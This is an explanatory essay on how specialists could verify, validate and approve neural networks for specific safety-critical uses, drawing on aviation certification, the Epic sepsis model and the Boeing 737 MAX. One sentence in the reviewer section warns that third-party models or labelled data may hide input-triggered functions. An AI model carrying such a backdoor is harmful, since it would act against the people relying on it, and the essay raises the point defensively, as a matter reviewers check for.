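# Expert verification and validation of neural networks for specific safety-critical uses

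## What approving a neural network involves

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes more from examples than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers now propose using such networks in *safety-critical* systems, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples include systems that find a runway through a camera or detect a pedestrian in the road. In aviation and several other fields, an authority must approve a safety-critical system before it is used, and the established approval methods were designed for ordinary software. Some engineers and regulators therefore think specialists should review each safety-critical network for its exact proposed use, since no general method yet shows such networks to be safe.

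Approval involves three parties. The *applicant* is the organisation that seeks approval to use the network, often the equipment's manufacturer. The *reviewers* are specialists, independent of the development team, who examine the applicant's evidence. The *authority* is the public body, or a body acting for it, that grants or refuses approval. The burden of proof is on the applicant, who must show that the system is safe enough.

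One hypothetical example is a neural network that helps guide a light aircraft's landing by finding the runway in camera images. The example is plausible because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a visual landing system from the Zurich start-up Daedalean among the use cases in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written requirements. *Validation* means checking that the requirements and the finished system suit the real use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes these as checking whether engineers built the system correctly and whether they built the right system. Two accidents with conventional software show the difference.

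NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, an uncrewed spacecraft, in September 1999. The project's documents required thruster data in metric units, but a program on the ground produced them in pound-force seconds, so the figures were too low by a factor of 4.45. Small errors in the estimated path built up over the nine-month flight. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft probably came within 57 kilometres of Mars, but it could survive no closer than 80. This was a failure of verification, because the requirement was sound but nobody checked in time whether the software met it.

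On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. The official accident report, transcribed by Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes the braking logic. The thrust reversers stayed locked until the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers of both main landing gears. The ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and so put weight on the wheels, stayed locked until the same condition held or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override these locks. The pilot, correcting for a crosswind, touched down on the right wheels alone. The left wheels touched down nine seconds and about 750 metres later, and the spoilers and reversers did not begin to work until then.

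The software met its specification, but the specification did not suit a one-sided landing on a wet runway. Even thorough testing of the logic against its requirements would not have exposed the problem. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, which included landing fast with too much tailwind, and treated the design as something that limited the crew's options. A similar case occurred in automated driving in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Fortune (2019) quoted investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

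### How a conventional function wins approval

The steps that the National Academies list for a functional safety assessment can be illustrated with a horn that warns a pilot who is about to land with the wheels up. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which identifies what can go wrong (a belly landing) and what would cause it (the pilot forgets the gear, or a switch sticks). They assess how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do, and they choose safeguards, here the horn. Next they write safety requirements, for instance that the horn must sound within one second whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear is not down. They design and build the system only after the requirements are written. Testers check the result against each requirement, and somebody checks that the horn helps in real landings. The applicant submits the documents, the authority certifies the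 system, and maintenance and monitoring continue for as long as it is in use.

Engineers draw this life cycle as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements for the whole system to requirements for single pieces of software, with the code at the bottom. The right arm goes up from tests of the pieces to tests of the whole, and the tests at each level check the requirements opposite them. The rigour the authority expects depends on the function's *integrity level*, a grade for how bad a failure would be. In aviation, the grades run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety.

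Tracing links the stages of the V. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA's Goodloe writes that engineers have to show at every step of refinement how the design leads back to the original requirements and safety analyses. Ideally, the specification ends up precise enough to define correctness formally. Given starting conditions ψ and requirements φ, a program is correct if, whenever it runs from a state where ψ holds, it stops in a state where φ holds. Undesired behaviour is then anything that violates φ.

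Software can pass every test even if some of its code was never run, so engineers also measure *coverage*, the extent to which the tests exercise the code. For the most critical aviation software, the guideline DO-178C requires a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must produce both outcomes of every decision in the code and both values of every condition within a decision. They must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. The horn's decision has two conditions, height and gear, and three tests are enough to cover it: low with the gear up (horn), low with the gear down (silence), and high with the gear up (silence). If requirement-based tests don't reach some of the code, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement specifies, and the applicant has to find out which.

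### What a neural network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For the runway network, the list going in is the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and the list coming out might be the positions of the runway's four corners. In between lie layers of small units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the *weight* of that input, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero, so that a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ gives

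max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The arithmetic gets no harder than this, but there is a lot of it. A network for images may have millions of weights.

An algorithm sets those weights during training. In *supervised learning*, the kind that EASA's concept paper treats most fully, people first label a large set of images with the right answers. The weights start at arbitrary values. The algorithm runs an image through the network, and a *cost function* measures how far the output is from the label. For example, if a person marked a corner at pixel column 412 and the network gives 430, the output is 18 pixels out. The algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the cost, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions over many images, the errors usually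 become small. Engineers hope that the network will also *generalise*, or give right answers for images outside the training set. When training ends, they freeze the weights, and the aircraft carries those fixed numbers and a short program that does the multiplying and adding.

### Where the conventional steps break

The first step to fail is tracing the software to its requirements. The program that runs the runway network consists of loops that multiply and add, and the same loops with other weights would recognise birds. A reviewer can trace every line of it to a requirement about multiplication without learning anything about runways. Everything specific to runways is in the weights. Training adjusted all of them together to reduce one total error, so an engineer cannot normally point to the weights that implement "do not mistake the taxiway for the runway". *Finding Common Ground for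 Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, gives the same reason, that people cannot interpret the numbers. The reviewer therefore cannot find the part of the network that fulfils a given requirement, or trace a weight back to a requirement, and so cannot pick out behaviour that nobody asked for.

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues proposed tracing each neuron to the input features that activate it, but found that existing techniques could do this only in part.

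Engineers can still write and test a requirement for the network as a whole, such as a maximum error in the position of a corner. But they cannot refine that requirement step by step into program logic, and for perception they may not know how to begin. Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird, given many gigabytes of bird pictures. A runway seen through rain is not much easier to specify. Where a network replaces a calculation that engineers already understand, as in aircraft collision avoidance, precise requirements exist and far more of the conventional method applies.

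For perception, the training examples have to serve as the specification, and the National Academies point out that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between training examples should get an answer between their labels. Examples can also specify the wrong thing. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for bears. A reviewer could have read and questioned the unsuitable condition at Warsaw, but if a million runway images happen to include none with standing water, there is no written condition for a reviewer to question.

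Code coverage is of little use for judging a network because every image sends numbers through every neuron, so a single test can reach 100 per cent, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Counting combinations of branches instead would require too many tests. The max function above gives each neuron two possible outcomes, zero or not zero, and Cheng and colleagues object that the possible combinations grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with only 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

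Researchers have looked for something usable between these extremes since 2017, when the DeepXplore paper introduced *neuron coverage*. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the many criteria that followed, which remain in dispute. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined one of the leading criteria and found that it departs from principles expected of any coverage measure, namely that extra tests should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not affect it.

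A network's errors also differ from those of the horn's program. When the horn's program has a bug, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and test the correction. A network with frozen weights is just as repeatable, but its errors can't be traced to a faulty line, so engineers measure how often it errs on a set of images. Suppose the runway network misplaces the runway in 10 of 10,000 test images. If all ten show wet runways at dusk, the error rate of 0.1 per cent gives little reassurance to an owner who flies from a place where it rains most evenings. The National Academies warn that training tends to improve accuracy on common cases while causing mistakes on rare ones. Retraining on the ten failures would change weights throughout the network, which might correct those ten but cause errors on other images.

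Assurance of a neural network often consists only of testing it on images that engineers held back from training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) rejects this as insufficient for a safety argument and proposes additional tests of whether a landing network relies on sound principles or accidental correlations. These tests check only necessary conditions, so they can give reason to doubt a network but cannot show that it is safe.

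### From a V to a W

In a joint report of March 2020, EASA and Daedalean proposed a fix that keeps the V for the system as a whole and adds steps for learning in its lower half, turning the diagram into a W. EASA calls the added work *learning assurance*. It consists of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model, and it supplements conventional software assurance.

The applicant starts at the top of the W with the requirements for the network, collects and prepares data on the way down, and trains the model at the first low point. On the climb to the middle peak, the applicant verifies that the trained model performs as required, generalises, and stays stable under small changes to its input. On the second descent, the applicant turns the verified model into software and hardware for the aircraft. This step is not trivial, because the model is trained on powerful computers,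 while the aircraft's computer is less powerful and may use less precise arithmetic. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) deals with this stage, in which the applicant has to show that the converted model keeps the properties of the verified one and must correct the implementation if it does not. On the last climb, the applicant returns to the ordinary tests of the whole system. Parts of the system that don't use machine learning go through an ordinary V in parallel.

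The W-shaped process substitutes other evidence for the lost traceability, and some of that evidence is hard to produce. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists among EASA's objectives numerical bounds on how well the model generalises and evidence that it behaves stably across all its *operating conditions*, the stated range of situations in which the system may be used. The guidance is unfinished, and EASA (2026) opened a further issue of its concept paper for comment until August.

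### One trained version for one use

An authority cannot approve a network's design once and then let the maker train as many copies as it likes, as an experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows. They trained several networks on the same data to suggest how a car should move on a motorway, given 84 numbers about its own speed, the vehicles around it and the road. A network should never suggest a fast move to the left when there is another vehicle on that side. The researchers calculated the highest leftward speed that each network could suggest in that situation. It was 0.47 metres per second for one network and 2.11 for another that was slightly larger. Not all of the networks were guaranteed to meet the safety requirement. Because the networks differed in size, the experiment does not isolate the effect of chance in training, but it does show that a network cannot be assumed safe because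 another trained on the same data behaves well.

Approval therefore applies to one trained version, with its weights frozen, on stated hardware, for one function under stated operating conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early American example. Collins Aerospace built a compact network that recommends a cruising level to the pilot, who can ignore it. Collins described the network's design, intended conditions, training data and test results to the Federal Aviation Administration, and the two then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules for that function. An approval for the runway network to guide light aircraft to paved runways in daylight would not cover night landings with the same weights or daylight landings with a retrained version.

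To begin a review of the runway network, the applicant and the authority would choose the reviewers and agree on what they may see. The applicant then defines the function and its operating conditions, and proposes a maximum failure rate before testing so that the results can't be used to negotiate the limit. The reviewers check the data and training, then the tests of how often the network fails, then any properties the applicant has proved mathematically. Next comes validation of the complete system, including the camera, pilot and safeguards. The authority then decides whether to approve the network, and must decide again when the network changes.

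## Why engineers would review each application separately

The argument for reviewing each network for its exact use has four premises:

1. How dangerous a network's errors are depends on what people use it for.
2. Evidence that a network works in one setting may not hold in another.
3. No general method yet shows that a network is safe in every use.
4. Companies and hospitals are putting such systems to work anyway.

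If all four are true, someone with the right knowledge should examine each safety-critical network before people depend on it. The proposal is interim, because researchers may eventually develop the general method.

### Early networks and advisory roles

*Practical assessment of neural network applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) describes a joint project of Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a British inspection and certification body. The team wrote guidelines for assessing neural networks and tried them on two applications. They found assessment practical, but thought the technology needed more standardisation and that developers needed to adopt good practice more widely.

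Paulo Lisboa surveyed the field for the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, in *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks* (2001). In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly cite Lisboa's report as an extensive review of such uses. They add that the networks had only advisory roles, in which the network makes a recommendation and a person decides, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more.

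Kurd and Kelly wanted to make larger roles possible for neural networks. They proposed that an applicant should argue that a network is "acceptably safe to perform a specified function within the safety-critical context". The applicant would have to show that the network computes the right function, behaves predictably and repeatably, tolerates faulty inputs and produces no hazardous outputs. These criteria apply to most kinds of network, but which outputs are hazardous depends on how the network is used.

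The advisory restriction likewise reduces the risk only if the person can recognise a bad recommendation and has time to reject it. A pilot can easily ignore a poor suggestion about cruising level from the Collins network. But a pilot 100 feet above the ground in mist has only a few seconds to notice that a display marks the runway in the wrong place.

### Errors matter more in some uses than in others

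Suppose a network fails to detect the runway in one image out of a thousand. If a map-maker uses it to catalogue airfields from aerial photographs, somebody can correct the map later. If it guides a landing, the danger depends largely on the aircraft's height when the error occurs, because a pilot who has time to look out of the window at 3,000 feet may not have time at 50 feet. The National Academies therefore favour dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and requiring much lower error rates in those where an error would do the most harm.

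Reviewers in different fields can share methods, because networks fail for much the same reasons in every use. They pick up accidental correlations, such as the one between bears and the snow behind them, and do worse on rare cases. But a test for accidental correlations produces a list of them, and somebody still has to judge which ones matter. A runway network that relies on the painted numbers at the runway's end might do well at large airports and badly at small airfields where the paint has worn off. A reviewer has to know about airfields as well as networks to see the problem.

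### The Epic sepsis model

Engineers call a difference between the data used for training or testing and the data encountered in use a *distribution shift*. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas. The best-documented case of the difference a new setting can make is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4 per cent increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed.

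Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to many American hospitals, released the program in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The program was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and is much simpler than a neural network. The case is therefore evidence about whether test results carry over from one place to another, not about the special difficulties of neural networks.

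In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They used the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The program had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared the scores with who developed sepsis. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent.

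Their main measure was the *area under the curve*, the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the program raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It caught the other 843, so only about one alert in eight was correct. Among the patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics from their doctors in time.

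The gap came partly from the change of hospital and partly from how Epic had defined sepsis and dated its onset. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the federal one and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients or hospitals. This was mainly a failure of validation, because the program did roughly what Epic had built it to do, but its warnings were of little use when they came after a doctor already suspected sepsis.

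Epic disputed the study in correspondence that the Pew Charitable Trusts describe in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The company objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently, had overlooked two published studies and had not calibrated the program to their own patients. The last objection may be fair, but in making it Epic also concedes that a hospital cannot simply install the program and expect the advertised performance.

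Later studies support this. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reviews external tests in which the first version's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so Epic's figures did hold at some hospitals. A second Michigan study, which Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, found that the program correctly identified high-risk patients 87 per cent of the time over a whole hospital stay. That fell to 53 per cent when the researchers counted only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. They suspected that the program's data reflected the doctors' own suspicions.

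Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It performed better than the old one at every site, with areas under the curve from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right this time.

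The sites still needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold might miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. All four health systems had also tuned the program to their own past patients, so the study did not measure how well an untuned copy would work. The researchers advise every hospital to run its own validation. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

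Evidence sometimes carries over, but Epic's customers had no way to tell in advance whether it would, and that is enough to justify reviewing each application separately.

The Michigan researchers evaluated Epic's program without studying its weights. They asked what Epic had designed it to predict and compared its scores with what happened to patients. Reviewers of a neural network can likewise examine the definitions, data, tests and safeguards. This helps answer the common objection that experts can't read a network's weights any better than other people can, but reviewers still can't rule out a fault that none of this evidence reveals.

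### General methods are unfinished

A 2025 National Academies study found that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. They rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

Frueh reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that George Pappas, who chaired the study committee, said machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion. The two figures are hard to compare directly because accuracy usually refers to single inputs, such as images, while the one-in-a-billion limit for flight control refers to an hour of operation. The gap looks wider when both are measured over an hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an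 hour, and a network that is right 97 per cent of the time would get 1,080 of them wrong. A well-designed system can survive many such errors, for instance by comparing successive images, but engineers would have to examine the whole system to judge whether it would survive them in a given aircraft.

The committee also found that engineers cannot check some important assumptions before deployment. Its main example is the *novelty detector*, a component that should raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. To measure how often the detector fails, engineers need novel inputs. But if they collect images of, say, runways under volcanic ash, they will usually want to train the network on them, and then the images are no longer novel. They can hold some back for testing, but the result is valid only if those images resemble the novel inputs that the network will encounter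 in use. Networks also tend to learn only the features that their task requires, so if some property of runways never varied in training, the detector may fail to detect a change in it.

This finding is a problem for expert review too, since reviewers can't check the assumption either. They can limit the damage if it proves false by insisting on narrower operating conditions or an independent backup. That is a reason to restrict networks, but not a reason to trust a reviewer's prediction of how a network will behave.

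*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a systematic review of ways to certify machine learning, which concluded that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof, monitoring during use and restrictions on the design each meet only some of the objectives. Somebody therefore has to choose a combination for each use and judge whether the remaining gaps are tolerable. No checklist yet replaces that judgement, which seems the best reason for involving specialists.

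The National Academies committee called for new standards, regulations and testing methods, some common to all sectors and some specific to each. It did not conclude that separate reviews would be enough.

### Whether deployment is waiting

Hospitals adopted Epic's program before there was independent evidence about it. The National Academies observe that people often assume a machine-learning product works until it is shown to fail, and that lower-risk sectors commonly accept demonstrations or testimonials as reasons to trust a product.

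In aviation, by contrast, an applicant needs approval before a network can guide an aircraft. If authorities had no way to review individual networks, probably none would fly until a general standard was ready. The draft aviation standard, ED-324, was still in development in September 2025, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). Separate review would therefore let some aviation networks into service earlier, although it would hold some back in hospitals.

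The National Academies committee wants makers in all sectors to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used. It says that safety is currently too often investigated after an accident. It also proposes wider use of bodies like the institutional review boards that oversee research on human subjects in the United States. Researchers typically submit their plans to such a board before an experiment begins, and the board reviews the work again as it changes. The researchers must also complete training in protecting human subjects. A group deploying machine learning in a safety-critical system would need a similar degree of planning and oversight.

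The comparison with medical experiments has limits. Participants in an experiment have normally agreed to take part, and the experiment ends. A self-driving car may be in use for fifteen years, among pedestrians who have not agreed to share the road with it. A board for neural networks would therefore need to consider more than the people who chose the product, and to keep reviewing it for much longer.

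### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is to ban neural networks from safety-critical systems until a general method exists. A ban needs few reviewers and gives nobody false confidence. In the slides for *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Missy Cummings of George Mason University states that generative AI, which produces text or images, should never be used in such systems. Cummings also calls for much more effort on testing and certification, so engineers can ban one class of networks and still review the rest. A complete ban would exclude even compact networks with modest roles, like the one from Collins, and could last for decades.

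One objection to slow reviews, as to bans, is that delay may lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled road deaths in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) under many assumptions about how quickly self-driving cars would spread and improve. In their model, waiting until the cars were 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver usually led to more deaths than allowing them once they were 10 per cent safer.

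That is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection but a weaker one against review, because the model assumes that the cars are 10 per cent safer, and someone has to check that. The harm from a delay also depends on what the network would replace. Holding back a good sepsis program could kill people, because the disease progresses quickly, but holding back the version that Michigan tested would have done much less harm, since it flagged only 183 patients whose treatment was late and raised false alerts in more than 6,000 stays.

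Others would prefer a general standard that every applicant must meet. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical framework for certifying AI and takes aviation as its model. It points out that no recorded commercial air crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under the DO-178 guidelines. This record is impressive, but it counts only software failures, so it leaves out accidents like the one at Warsaw. It also comes from programs whose code engineers could trace to requirements, a step that fails for neural networks.

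A standard is much easier to apply at scale. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and a program like Epic's would need a separate judgement for each of several hundred hospitals. Reviewers could save effort by examining the common parts once and asking each hospital only for a test on its own patients. They could also reserve full reviews for uses in which a failure could kill someone. Even so, separate review would be slower and more expensive than applying a settled standard, and it might be unworkable for a product with many small variations.

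The two approaches can be combined. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, recommends mandatory certification of both the model and its application. This would include, for example, checking whether a system trained in simulation works in the real world. Separate reviews could also provide the experience on which to base a standard. Some governments, including Singapore's, already use *regulatory sandboxes* in a similar way, according to the National Academies. These are supervised trials that help regulators develop rules before a technology reaches the wider public.

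Makers know their own products best and could certify them quickly, but they can miss mistakes in their own assumptions. No one has shown that Epic's first evaluation was dishonest, but the company used the same questionable definition of sepsis to build the program and to judge it, so its tests could not expose the mistake. To avoid this problem, the National Academies want a separate team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data for verification and validation. Epic's figures for the second version were accurate, but hospitals could be confident of that only after outsiders had checked them.

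Independent approval can lead people to trust a network more than the evidence justifies. A hospital might skip its own test because reviewers had approved the program for another hospital. Stating the version, place and operating conditions in the approval makes this mistake less likely, but a busy buyer may still overlook those limits.

Finally, authorities could let networks into use and correct them after accidents. Some correction is unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every novel input. The National Academies want an independent body to analyse crashes and near misses, and a process that forces makers to fix the causes in systems already in use. But relying mainly on correction means that somebody must be hurt, and somebody else must notice why, before a network is fixed. The cause can be hard to notice. Unlike a runway overrun, which is hard to miss, a sepsis death after a reassuringly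 low score looks much like any other sepsis death, and it took a study of 38,455 hospital stays to show how often Michigan's scores were wrong.

### What would make separate review unnecessary

Even if networks became more accurate, somebody would still have to establish their accuracy in each new setting. Engineers lack a method for predicting how often a network will fail in a place where nobody has tested it. For sepsis, such a method would take a description of the hospitals in Michigan and Cleveland and predict areas under the curve of about 0.82 and 0.92 before either installed the program. Researchers have begun to look for what explains the variation, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes one such search, which used more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. If such predictions proved right for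 many networks and many uses, including the rare and dangerous cases, an authority could write the method into a standard and ordinary inspectors could apply it.

An applicant might achieve the same thing by proving mathematically that the runway network's error stays below a stated limit for every image that could arise in the operating conditions. The National Academies identify two obstacles. Proof methods were orders of magnitude behind the leading perception networks when their committee reported. Also, most proofs concern small changes to an image's pixels, and nobody can describe a change in the weather so simply. One promising approach is to train a second network to simulate such changes and then prove results about the simulated images. Those results would apply to real rain only if the simulation were accurate, so researchers would also need a way to check the simulation.

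If authorities had either result, they could treat a neural network much like other software. They would still have to check that the requirements suit the use.

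## Who the reviewers are and what they must be allowed to see

Reviewing the runway network takes more kinds of knowledge than one person is likely to have. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an authority set up a group covering safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. In British guidance, the *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), the ISA Working Group likewise expects the team as a whole, rather than each member, to have the necessary competence.

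### What each specialist can catch

A pilot or airfield specialist knows what a correct answer looks like. For example, some runways have a displaced threshold, meaning aircraft may not land on the first stretch of pavement. On such a runway, a network that marks the corners of the pavement would guide the pilot to land too early. Its test score could still be excellent if the people who labelled the images marked the same corners.

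A safety engineer studies how failures combine. If the backup that checks the network uses the same camera, one smear of oil on the lens can disable both. A machine-learning specialist might notice that the training and test images came from the same flights, so the network was tested on near-copies of its training images. A statistician would ask how many landings the test covered, because successive images from one approach are almost identical, and ten thousand images from 20 landings are much weaker evidence than ten thousand independent images.

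A human-factors specialist watches pilots use the display and might find that they stop looking out of the window after fifty good landings. A security specialist asks who could have altered the images, labels or weights. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, warns that models or labelled data from third parties may contain hidden functions that a particular input triggers. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a function because they wouldn't include the trigger.

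Reviewers also have to deliver unwelcome news. The ISA Working Group therefore lists resisting improper influence and recognising threats to independence among an assessor's skills. It notes that organisations hiring an assessor do not usually specify these qualities. They ask instead about training, qualifications and experience, and they need enough competence of their own to judge the answers. Judging them could be difficult for an authority that has never employed a machine-learning specialist.

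### Degrees of independence

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets the assessor's independence according to a function's *safety integrity level*. The levels run from 1 to 4, and level 4 is the most demanding. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* gives the minimums from the 2010 edition:

| Safety integrity level | Who may assess the system |
|---|---|
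| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person, but preferably an independent department |
| 3 | An independent department, but preferably an independent organisation |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

A colleague can spot a mistake that the designer has stopped seeing, but may share the designer's manager and deadline. A separate department has its own manager but still belongs to a company that wants to sell the product. An outside organisation avoids both problems, although it may hope for more work from the applicant.

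According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), the stricter levels of independence are meant to protect against self-confirmation bias as well as technical error. Intertek adds that many companies find out late in a project that their assessors are too close to the development team. Intertek sells outside assessments, so it has an interest in this argument, but it is still sensible to settle the reviewers' independence at the start.

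Under the standard, a company can use its own assessment body as an independent organisation, instead of hiring an outside company, if that body has separate management and resources, according to an explanation from the standard's publisher reprinted by the equipment maker Omron (2025). But a small company may have to hire outsiders to find even one independent person.

These levels are a useful guide for neural networks, but meeting them would not make a network acceptable under the standard. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen interprets the 2010 edition as not permitting artificial intelligence at all, partly because of the problems with specification and code review. In a conventional assessment, Lundteigen writes, one or two people may prepare for a few days, spend another day or two on interviews and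 a visit, and check a sample of the main documents. The runway network would need much more, since many of the faults described above would not appear in those documents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Reviewers can satisfy the formal rules and still lack independence, as the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The aircraft's flight-control software, which was conventional software rather than a neural network, included a function called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

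The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) records that a Boeing vice president was the company's senior administrator of this arrangement. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the 737 MAX. The FAA still did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not ensure the Boeing employees were independent enough, and mentioned concerns about undue pressure on them.

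Business Jet Traveler, reporting on the House committee's findings, describes a Boeing employee with delegated authority who raised concerns inside the company in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly. The employee did not report them to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and they blame "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Readers may discount some of the report's language as partisan. But the inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the reviewers' independence, and the committee's main point, that an aircraft that complied with the rules crashed twice in less than five months, is hard to dispute.

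Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the design better than anyone at the authority, but the authority may then learn only what those engineers decide to pass on. For the runway network, the authority could let the applicant's staff do much of the checking, but it should receive their objections directly and unedited. It should also have a few people who understand the design well enough to ask about something nobody has mentioned. Asking such questions is harder with a neural network, whose weights do not show what it relies on, than with MCAS, whose design showed that it relied on one sensor.

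The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations from the inspector general, whose office still lists two as open. One of the two would update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, as a maker would by installing the runway network in an older light aircraft.

### What reviewers need

Nuclear regulators have thought about reviewers' access for longer than most. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) is the common position of eleven organisations from nine countries, and the task force considers it applicable to machine learning. Its chapter on *smart sensors*, instruments that contain their own software, describes an access problem that reviewers of neural networks also face. The task force holds that only independent assessment with full access to the design documents can demonstrate high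 reliability, but suppliers do not normally provide that access. They may worry that a review would reveal faults in their products, though that possibility is a good reason to hold one. They also want to protect their intellectual property and save time, or they argue that an earlier certificate should be enough.

The task force recommends more access for more demanding uses. If a sensor is allowed to fail more often than once in every 100 times it is needed, the reviewers may not have to see its source code. At one in 100 they normally should see it, and at one in 1,000 they must analyse it rigorously. If a supplier refuses to share the code at the one-in-100 level, the plant's operator can still proceed, but it has to show that it tried to get the code and that no suitable alternative exists, and then test the sensor statistically.

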